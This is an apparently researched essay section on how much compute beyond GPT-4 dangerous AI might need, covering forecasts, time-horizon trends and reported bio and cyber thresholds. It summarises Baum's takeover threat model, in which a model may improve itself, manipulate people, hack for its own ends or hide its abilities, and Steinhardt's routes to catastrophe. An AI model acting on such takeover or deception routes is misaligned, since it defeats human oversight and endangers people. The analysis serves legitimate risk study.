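The slowdown accounts for people being much worse than an ideal judge at telling who wrote a text. A person who notices only a fiftieth of the evidence needs fifty times as much text. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, in which volunteers uncover a text word by word until they are 90 percent sure who wrote it, but without the results they had to guess the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a median of 53.

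At GPT-4's compute, DeepMind's original constants give a reducible loss of about 0.14 for the best mix of parameters and data. An ideal judge would need about 13 tokens to spot such a model, and a person with a slowdown of 53 would need about 670. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI's staff guessed that transformative AI would require a length between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, a range with a geometric midpoint near 21,000.

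The next table applies the formula to these lengths. It shows how many tenfold steps beyond GPT-4 it would take before a model could leave the judge unsure, for three values of the slowdown that cover most of Epoch AI's range.

| Length of convincing text | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 53 | Slowdown of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 7.9 | 3.1 | Already passed |
| 5,600 tokens (one paper) | 10.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
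| 21,000 tokens | 14.5 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| 222,000 tokens | 21.2 | 16.4 | 11.6 |

The middle estimate of 9.7 steps, or about 10^35 FLOP with 2023 methods, is close to Cotra's. This agreement is less meaningful than it looks because two guesses, the length and the slowdown, can move the answer by twenty steps. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* tried other plausible values and found that the forecast could shift by decades. Using the corrected constants that Epoch AI published in 2024 also lowers the middle estimate to about seven steps.

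Barnett and Besiroglu call their result an upper bound because being indistinguishable from a scientist is enough to make a model competent but isn't required for competence. A Go program can beat every human player and still make moves that no human would. AI could also transform the world by some route other than writing papers, or learn science more efficiently than by imitating people. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* describes the method as a limit on how hard such a model could be to train, not as a prediction of how developers will train one.

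The scaling law suggests that this limit is much too high. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the text a model can pass off as human by only 42 percent. At that rate, GPT-4 should have imitated a person for about twice as long as GPT-3, but its time horizon was 36 times as long. These measures differ, but a model doesn't have to remove every quirk from its prose before it can do longer tasks. Reinforcement learning widens the gap between the two measures, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them.

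The bound could also be too low. The scaling law may not hold for another ten orders of magnitude. A model could also write a convincing but incorrect paper, for example by reporting an experiment that nobody did. The method deals with this by allowing the judge tools and unlimited time, but the slowdown for such a judge would be much smaller, which moves the answer towards the left-hand column.

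Epoch AI wanted a central estimate as well as a bound, so it multiplied the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP by five-sevenths. This lowered 10^35 to about 10^32, just under seven orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. Its model combined this estimate with growth in spending, hardware and algorithms, and gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after 2084 or not at all this century. Transformative AI could therefore require seven or even ten orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 and still arrive soon, if effective compute is growing about tenfold a year.

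Experienced forecasters were far more doubtful. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that participants in a large forecasting tournament on existential risks gave transformative AI less than a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2070. But Epoch AI's model, run with their own forecasts of investment and algorithmic progress, still predicted transformative AI by 2070. Slower growth alone can't explain their doubt, so they presumably rejected the premise that enough compute would produce transformative AI.

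### The argument that scaling is not enough

Cotra gave only 10 percent to the possibility that all her anchors were much too low. Some prominent AI researchers think something like this is the most likely case. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote in 2022 that "scaling is not enough" (Baum 2024, *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that deep learning needs to be combined with other methods. Baum also cites interviews in which experts disagreed about whether deep learning could handle every kind of intelligence.

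LeCun's best argument is that people learn how the world works mostly by watching and acting, and text leaves much of this out. People plan by imagining the consequences of different actions. Predicting the next word doesn't require a model to learn those consequences, so he argues that a larger model would predict words better but still be unable to plan. He adds that errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 percent chance of taking an answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 500 tokens stays correct less than 1 percent of the time.

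This calculation is right only if the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them. Reinforcement learning trains models to check their work and try again, which is a large part of why they now complete tasks that take many thousands of tokens. LeCun's best-known specific prediction, from early 2022, was that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. OpenAI's models could answer such questions within about a year.

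The wider claim about the physical world has held up better. A lack of practical knowledge that nobody has written down could still be a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to grow a pathogen in a laboratory.

Marcus argues that language models invent facts and fail on problems that look unfamiliar because they recognise statistical patterns without forming a proper understanding of the world. He wants them combined with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall.

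GPT-4's failures at planning were the strongest evidence for this view when Baum wrote. Researchers had asked it for a sentence that still makes sense with its words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". Even after a hint about the right grammatical form, it offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". By 2026, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), models could often complete enormous software engineering jobs if the results were easy to check, which a system that can't plan could not do. The ease of checking matters because Marcus's complaint was always that the models are unreliable, and unreliable work is usable when it is easy to check.

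To critics who say events have refuted him, Marcus could also fairly reply that the systems of 2026 are more than scaled-up text predictors. They run programs, search databases and use proof checkers, all of which follow explicit rules. This is arguably the combination he asked for, although developers mostly let the model decide when to use the tools and did not build the rules into the network.

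Pretraining did seem to stall for a time. GPT-4.5 was a disappointment, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) took GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from further pretraining compared with reinforcement learning. In the autumn of 2025 the evidence still seemed to support predictions of a limit to pretraining, but then OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply. Baum also quotes a forecast that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text by 2026. They may have done so, but that didn't prevent the steepest improvement in the series.

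The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that scaling laws predict a model's loss, and that no law connects loss to the abilities people care about. They also think that an AI's effect on the world depends less on what it can do in a test than on how quickly organisations adopt it and how much control they give it. They see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, as electricity did, and leave time to respond.

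Their point about loss fits the evidence that researchers have predicted individual abilities badly. But an unpredictable ability can also come earlier than expected. Their argument about adoption is strong for hospitals, courts and factories. It is weaker for the dangers that concern developers most, because someone planning an attack doesn't have to wait for an institution to approve the tool, and AI companies adopt their own models at once.

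In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce artificial general intelligence. Their claim would be hard to test now, because no leading developer relies on scaling alone. In the wider dispute, whether the sceptics were right depends on what "scaling" means. They were largely right that developers would need something besides more pretraining on text. But if scaling means putting more compute into neural networks by any method that works, including reinforcement learning and long reasoning, most of their specific predictions have failed.

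### Baum's comparison with the needs of a takeover

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined the most extreme danger, in which AI systems take control of the world and cause a catastrophe. He considered rapid scenarios, in which a single system improves itself, outwits its creators and seizes control, and gradual ones, in which people hand over more and more of the economy to AI systems until they can no longer manage without them or stop them.

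He drew seven characteristics from earlier work on AI takeover, mainly Nick Bostrom's, and compared them with the language models of 2024.

| Characteristic | What a takeover might require | What Baum found in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities, perhaps in a self-reinforcing cycle | Models improved themselves only in narrow areas; industrial research and spending drove progress |
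| Strategizing | Planning towards distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor results on basic planning tasks |
| Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | Some success at deception, more so in advanced models |
| Hacking | Breaking into systems for its own purposes | Useful to human attackers, but no autonomous operations at the level needed |
| Technology research | Developing powerful technology on its own | Narrow tools for human scientists |
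| Economic productivity | Earning money, or making human workers unnecessary | Real but limited gains, and developers were losing money |
| Dangerous goals | Wanting something that leads to takeover and catastrophe | Unclear |

Baum's formula for the risk is:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

P_T, the probability that the system could take over, depends on the first six characteristics. P_K, the probability that a catastrophic takeover would follow if the system could take over, depends on its goals. He judged P_T to be low, "perhaps very low", for the models of the time, mostly because they were very bad at strategy. He would not put it at zero, since the models might have undiscovered abilities, might be hiding abilities, or might need less ability to take over than the theory implies.

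The list is useful for answering people who treat every impressive model as a step towards takeover, because a system could write excellent exploits and still be unable to keep control of a stolen server for a week. But the list is not a set of strict requirements, as Baum himself says, and several of its entries are out of date.

The hacking entry changed most, because Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra was doing what testers had asked, so Baum's distinction between a tool and a system pursuing its own ends still applies, but it now depends on the model's aims rather than its skill. In technology research, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result goes far beyond what Baum meant by a tool for human scientists, though it isn't a weapon or a means of gaining power.

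Baum wrote that intelligence amplification would be a much bigger concern if existing language models were doing most of the cutting-edge research. METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is a move in that direction, but it falls short because AI can account for most of the added speed without doing most of the research.

Baum also expected that models that were "only minor deviations from the current state of the art" would be unlikely to pose a significant takeover risk, while larger ones might. He sketched a curve in which the risk rises with a model's size and then levels off, perhaps before it becomes serious. He thought deep learning probably had fundamental limits. But a small increase in size turned out to be a poor sign that a model's abilities would change little. The models that made his entries on hacking and research obsolete appeared within two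 and a half years, and the outside estimates for 2026 put even the largest at only a little more than one order of magnitude beyond GPT-4 in raw compute.

His practical advice depends less on that curve. He opposed drastic measures such as a worldwide ban enforced by air strikes, which Yudkowsky had proposed, because they could start a war over systems that were far from capable of a takeover. He recommended instead that governments and companies watch the characteristics on his list and be ready to halt research if those characteristics changed significantly.

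## Estimates that put the danger within about three orders of magnitude

Other forecasters projected the recent pace of AI improvement a few years ahead, paying little attention to the brain. They expected serious danger within about 1,000 times GPT-4's raw compute.

### Two forecasts from 2023

Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the head of Anthropic warned the US Senate that within two to three years AI systems might supply all the missing knowledge for a large-scale biological attack, unless developers added safeguards (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying the steps that nobody can learn from Google or textbooks. The models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably", and Amodei extrapolated from that to reach his estimate. He suspected that similar misuse was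 possible with cyberattacks and with chemical and nuclear weapons. He put no date on the more distant danger of AI systems that escape human control.

His testimony included growth rates, so his dates can be converted into tenfold steps. He said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year and that chip speed doubled every one to two years. Raw compute therefore grows 2.8-fold a year at the slow end (2 × 1.4) and tenfold at the fast end (5 × 2). Two slow years multiply it by 8, which is 0.9 steps, and three fast years multiply it by 1,000, which is 3 steps. He also thought algorithms became twice as efficient each year, which raises the range to between 1.5 and 3.9 steps of effective compute.

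Outsiders could not check the extrapolation because Amodei described the study only in very general terms and gave no scores. The extrapolation also assumes that the remaining steps are about as hard as the ones the models had already learned, which may not be true of practical laboratory skills.

A month earlier, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had published a longer-range forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023). It described a hypothetical successor to GPT-4 that he called GPT-2030. To estimate its training compute, he combined two forecasts of the largest training run in 2030, one of 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP based on past growth and one of 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their geometric mean is about 10^28 FLOP, or 2.7 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4.

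Steinhardt expected this model to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, but he was just as concerned about how many copies could run at once. A company that has trained a model still has the chips it used, so he calculated how much work they could do. GPT-3's training compute would be enough for the model to process 9 × 10^11 tokens. He estimated that people think at about 500 tokens a minute, so this is equivalent to 3,400 years of human thought. For GPT-2030 he multiplied by 180, the square root of the growth in training compute, because part of that growth goes into making the model larger, and a larger model needs more compute for each token. He multiplied by another 4 because GPT-3 was larger than optimal for its training compute. After an allowance for scarce data, he arrived at 1.8 million years of work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. If the copies worked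 at five times human speed, they would finish it in 2.4 months.

Hacking suits such a workforce because the copies can attack many targets in parallel and check for themselves whether an exploit works. Steinhardt thought the main limit would be autonomy, and guessed that GPT-2030 could do several human days' worth of work before it needed correction. That November, in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, Steinhardt (2023) sketched four routes to catastrophe: an AI with an overriding drive to gather information, cutthroat competition between AI systems that ends in a takeover, a self-copying cyberattack, and an engineered pathogen. He didn't consider any of them likely on its own.

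If Steinhardt is right about the copies, training compute is an incomplete measure of danger, because a company that buys ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model to do hacking or research.

### Aschenbrenner's sum

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his 2024 series Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner calculated whether models could do the whole job of an AI researcher by the end of 2027. If they could, he thought, millions of copies might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and superintelligence would soon follow.

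He started with raw compute, which had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Companies were planning clusters of chips worth tens of billions of dollars, so he thought two more orders of magnitude very likely by the end of 2027 and three plausible. Algorithmic efficiency had also been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so he added another two, with a range of one to three. The total was three to six orders of magnitude of effective compute, and his best guess was about five. As an illustration, he said a company would be able to train a model as good as GPT-4 in a minute instead of three months. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so that speedup is slightly over five orders of magnitude.

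He also expected progress from "unhobbling", which meant removing the handicaps that keep a model from using what it has learned, but he left it out of the total because he could not measure it in the same units. GPT-4 could not use a computer properly, had no long-term memory, and mostly answered without thinking first. He estimated that it could think coherently for a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would match months. In research on the board game Hex, about 16 times as much thinking had made up for a tenfold decrease in training. At that rate, 10,000 times as much thinking would be worth about three tenfold increases in pretraining.

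By December 2026, three of the forecast's four years had passed. The table compares the progress expected by then at a steady pace with the estimates given earlier for each term.

| Term | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Forecast to end of 2027 | Due by end of 2026 | Estimate for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 1.4 for the largest known run |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0.8 to 2.3 | 0.7 to 3.7, depending on the method |
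| Both together | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 | 2.3 to 4.5 | 0.5 to 1.9, from OpenAI's loss |
| Unhobbling | Base model to chatbot | Chatbot to agent | No figure | 22 ECI points from GPT-4o to o3 at almost equal loss |

The forecast for raw compute has been too high so far. Compute might still come close to the forecast's lower end, since Nesov expects Anthropic's delayed run in January 2027 to reach 1.9 steps. Reaching the upper end would take a run about 14 times larger. For algorithms, the forecast of half an order of magnitude a year is near the middle of later estimates, but these vary too widely to show whether it was right. The loss of OpenAI's base models reflects both compute and algorithms, and it suggests that the models improved less than forecast.

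Unhobbling contributed far more than one would guess from the headline figure of five orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner suspected this, writing that an AI able to replace a remote worker would probably need a better base model than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better". That remark has held up better than his sum, and it implies that some dangers could be less than a tenfold increase in raw scale beyond GPT-4.

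### The training runs in *AI 2027*

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which a leading company automates AI research during 2027 and soon builds superintelligence. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) calculates how large the company's training runs would be. A fictional model called Agent-2 trains from April 2026 to March 2027, when the world has chips equivalent to 38 million H100s. The company uses 14 percent of this capacity and devotes 36 percent of its share to training, the equivalent of about 1.9 million H100s. If each performs 10^15 operations per second at 30 percent utilisation, together they perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, roughly 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

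After Agent-2, the company does no more large pretraining runs. Its next two models add only 10^28 FLOP each, which brings total training compute to 3.3 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4. Over the same year, AI goes from making research 4 times as fast to 2,000 times as fast. Nearly all the escalation in this scenario therefore comes after the third order of magnitude, from better algorithms that AI systems discover themselves, and anyone tracking only training compute would miss most of it.

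Dean called the forecasts of chip production and of each company's share "uncertain but informed", and the division of compute within a company a best guess. The caution was justified. The world's stock of AI compute grew faster than Dean expected, tripling in 2025, according to Epoch AI, rather than growing 2.25-fold a year. But the scenario's first training run was expected to reach 10^27 FLOP by May 2025, and all known runs were still smaller than that in December 2026.

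| Forecaster | Ability | Expected | Raw tenfold steps beyond GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Superhuman hacking, programming and mathematics | 2030 | 2.7 |
| Amodei | Knowledge for a large biological attack | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Aschenbrenner | The whole job of an AI researcher | End of 2027 | 2 to 3 |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman programming | Early 2027 | 3.0 |

These forecasts agree less than the last column suggests. Filling in the gaps in a novice's knowledge is much easier than replacing a researcher, so if Amodei places the first as far beyond GPT-4 as Aschenbrenner places the second, they must disagree about something. The figures are similar partly because all four forecasters looked a few years ahead and expected raw compute to keep growing at about its past rate, which gives an increase of two or three orders of magnitude.

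### How METR measures time horizons

A more direct method is to extrapolate what models can do. The best-known measure is the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its researchers calculate it. They collected more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with clear instructions and results that a program can score. To find out how long most of the tasks take, they paid skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do them as fast as possible. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

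chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and 9 percent of 120-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

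GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Epoch AI found a 25-fold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so GPT-4's was about five and a half minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which is about 130 times as long as GPT-4's. Nesov's revised guess is that the Opus 4 series used only 3.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

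Horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023, according to METR (2026). With METR's previous set of tasks, the figure since 2023 was 165 days. In August 2025, Redwood Research found a similar speed-up, estimating a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The next table projects horizons forward from Opus 4.6's 12 hours at both of METR's current rates.

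| Time horizon | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | January 2030 |

The starting point is very uncertain because Opus 4.6 could complete almost every task in the test. The 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which at the faster rate could by itself move the dates about ten months earlier or five months later. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues were still reporting rapid improvement in November, but the 12-hour figure is still the latest with a usable interval.

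*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's public data to see how much the results depend on the times recorded for humans doing the tasks. METR counts only successful human attempts and treats their average as exact. Including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate, so such errors matter much less for dates than for the claim that a particular model can do a day's work. The re-analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

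### From a time horizon to a dangerous task

A forecaster can turn a horizon into a forecast of danger by estimating how long a skilled person would need for the dangerous task and finding when the trend reaches that length. If an expert would need one working month to break into a certain well-defended network, for example, the faster trend puts a model's chance of success at 50% in June 2027.

This reasoning is most reliable for cyberattacks, which resemble METR's tasks. In other fields METR found similar exponential growth but very different absolute levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A model's 12-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence of how well it could guide somebody through growing a virus.

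METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They require no knowledge of a particular workplace, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, could do in two hours. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. Hong found a similar gap on Epoch AI's own work. An attack on a real organisation is also messy, and defenders who respond make it harder.

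A 50% chance of success may be far too low for a plot in which one mistake alerts the police, but it may be more than enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But repeated attempts help less than the formula suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so twenty more attempts would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

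The horizon may understate the danger in one respect. METR doesn't count a job as long if many workers could split it up, so it treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task. Searching a huge program for a security flaw is that kind of job, so a model with a short horizon could do it if its owner ran enough copies. Steinhardt was worried about this possibility.

### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

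A different argument for caution doesn't depend on forecasting what models will be able to do. If models could become catastrophically dangerous at any of the next several tenfold increases in scale, and nobody can tell which, each increase carries some risk, even if it is probably safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen at which point, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them more money, but one rung somewhere above them sets off an explosion that kills everyone. Both men want companies to stop building more powerful AI, and Yudkowsky's article called for a worldwide ceiling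 on training compute.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, drew a more moderate conclusion from similar uncertainty. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he called the risk from rapid AI development very large and thought a lasting global pause would reduce it. But he thought the risk at the time was low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan to detect and respond to growing danger.

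The estimated risk depends on how likely someone thinks it is that the threshold lies within each tenfold step. The table shows the risk under four hypothetical views of where the threshold lies, all of which assume that GPT-4 was below it.

| View of the threshold | Chance it lies in the first step beyond GPT-4 | Chance it lies in the first three | Chance it lies in the third, if the first two were safe |
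|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere in the next 10 steps | 10% | 30% | 12.5% |
| As above, but with an even chance that no amount of scaling is enough | 5% | 15% | 5.6% |
| Bell curve centred on 8 steps, standard deviation 3 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| Bell curve centred on 2 steps, standard deviation 1.5 | 18% | 72% | 50% |

The risk of the first step varies 30-fold between the two bell curves, so being uncertain about the threshold is not enough to determine the risk. Even the neutral view in the top row depends heavily on the assumed length of the range. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next three steps, there is a 33 percent chance that it falls in the first. If it is equally likely to be anywhere up to Cotra's evolution anchor, almost 16 steps away, the chance is about 6 percent.

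How a safe step changes the estimate depends on the view. In the top row, each safe step makes the next one riskier, because the threshold has to be somewhere in the remaining range. In the row below, safe steps also raise the chance that scaling will never be enough, from 50 to 67 percent after five steps. Anyone who had applied the top row's view to GPT-2 in 2019 would have given a 40 percent chance of crossing the threshold within four steps, roughly the distance to GPT-4. No catastrophe followed, which counts against that view, but only mildly, because it implied a 60 percent chance of that outcome.

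Aschenbrenner argues for spreading uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. He expected effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s and much more slowly afterwards, once companies could no longer multiply their spending or specialise their chips further. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over those orders must therefore put a large share of it on this decade. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and at that rate the top row implies a risk of about 12 percent a year. If the steps are in raw compute and it grows only 2.5-fold a year, like the supply of new chips, the same row implies 4 percent a year. But that lower figure ignores improvements in methods, which bring the threshold closer.

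These are chances of crossing a threshold, not of catastrophe. If one dangerous model in ten leads to disaster, the first step in the top row has a 1 percent chance of causing one, which is still far above the risk accepted in aviation. If testers catch nine dangerous models out of ten and the company then stops, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. Christiano's position depends on tests of roughly that quality. Yudkowsky and Soares don't trust tests to give a warning in time, which explains more of their disagreement with Christiano than any difference over where the threshold lies.

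### Trend lines without a mechanism

Critics of the near-term forecasts object that a straight line on a chart doesn't explain why progress should continue. Aschenbrenner tells his readers to "trust the trendline", though he admits that a shortage of training data could stall progress. METR finds that an exponential curve fits its data much better than a linear one. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, but it notes that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and that small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore can't show where growth will stop.

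People who extrapolated from past progress have nevertheless been more accurate than people who expected progress to stall. In 2021, forecasters and researchers expected little progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, but within a year the best score rose from about 5 percent to 50 percent. In January 2026, Cotra thought the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would be under 15 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6's result, she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

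Progress has also continued when one of its causes weakened. For example, reasoning models improved quickly while OpenAI's pretraining was stuck. That may be because companies move their money and researchers to whatever works. This could explain steady general progress, but it is a poor guide to any particular danger, since companies focus on skills that customers pay for.

METR's findings at Anthropic also give some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which could make growth faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. In one year, raw compute would grow by only 0.4 orders of magnitude at the pace of chip supply, or 0.7 at its older fivefold pace, so this is the nearest estimate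 in terms of compute. It is fragile because it extrapolates from a single, roughly measured speed-up and assumes that a shortage of chips for experiments won't slow progress.

### Forecasters with a stake

Several of these forecasters could profit from being believed. When Amodei testified, Anthropic had taken about $300 million from Google, according to IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*. A warning that AI will soon be powerful also advertises a company that builds it. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside his essays. The fund would probably attract more money if investors accepted his forecast.

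AI companies also have an incentive not to exaggerate, because calling their future products dangerous invites regulation. In the same testimony, Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests that he said could slow development substantially. A motive to exaggerate is mainly a reason to ask whether others can check the claim. ErnestScribbler could rework METR's time horizons because METR publishes its data and code, but outsiders have never been able to check Amodei's biology study that way.

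## Which thresholds have been crossed, and at what scale

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found that their models had reached several danger thresholds, or that they could no longer rule this out. The first thresholds concerned biological weapons, and later ones concerned cyberattacks. Outside estimates of these models' training compute, where they exist, are all less than 100 times GPT-4's.

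### Biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They include tighter protection of the model's parameters against theft, and classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon of these types. After testing Opus 4, it could no longer rule this out, though it had not established that the model could give such help. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

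In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs programs on a user's behalf, and treated it as High capability in biology. In June, as its models approached that level, OpenAI had already set out how it would strengthen its safeguards and testing. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

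Neither decision fixes the date on which the ability appeared, if it has appeared at all.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is much better, because testers can build a realistic network and let a model attack it. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Seven months later, OpenAI had direct evidence for the level above High.

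The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models on practice networks it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

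With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck. But if the 32 steps were independent, a real doubling would only require the error rate per step to fall from 3.7 to 1.6 percent, and a developer might achieve that by training one model further.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview did not formally cross one. OpenAI would probably have rated Mythos Preview High, the level it gave its own models at the time.

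AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, from September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 and needed about five hours (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Twelve successes out of 12 imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate above about 78 percent.

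AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A real company with alert security staff would be a harder target. AISI still thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

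The change from constant failure to constant success came with a surprisingly small improvement in pretraining. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.828 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.783 for GPT-6 Astra, which is equivalent to 0.2 to 0.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute under the conversion assumptions used earlier. Post-training also improved by an unknown amount, so pretraining may explain only part of the change.

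On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra did, after the model had broken into hardened software. The security company Irregular found more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether the models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
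| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. Still, OpenAI's threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model that fails most Hard challenges and every Elite one meets that description only on a generous reading, though an attacker would not need a model that can break into everything. The AISI results better fit the threshold's other condition, which is devising and carrying out a novel attack given only a goal.

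### Automated AI research

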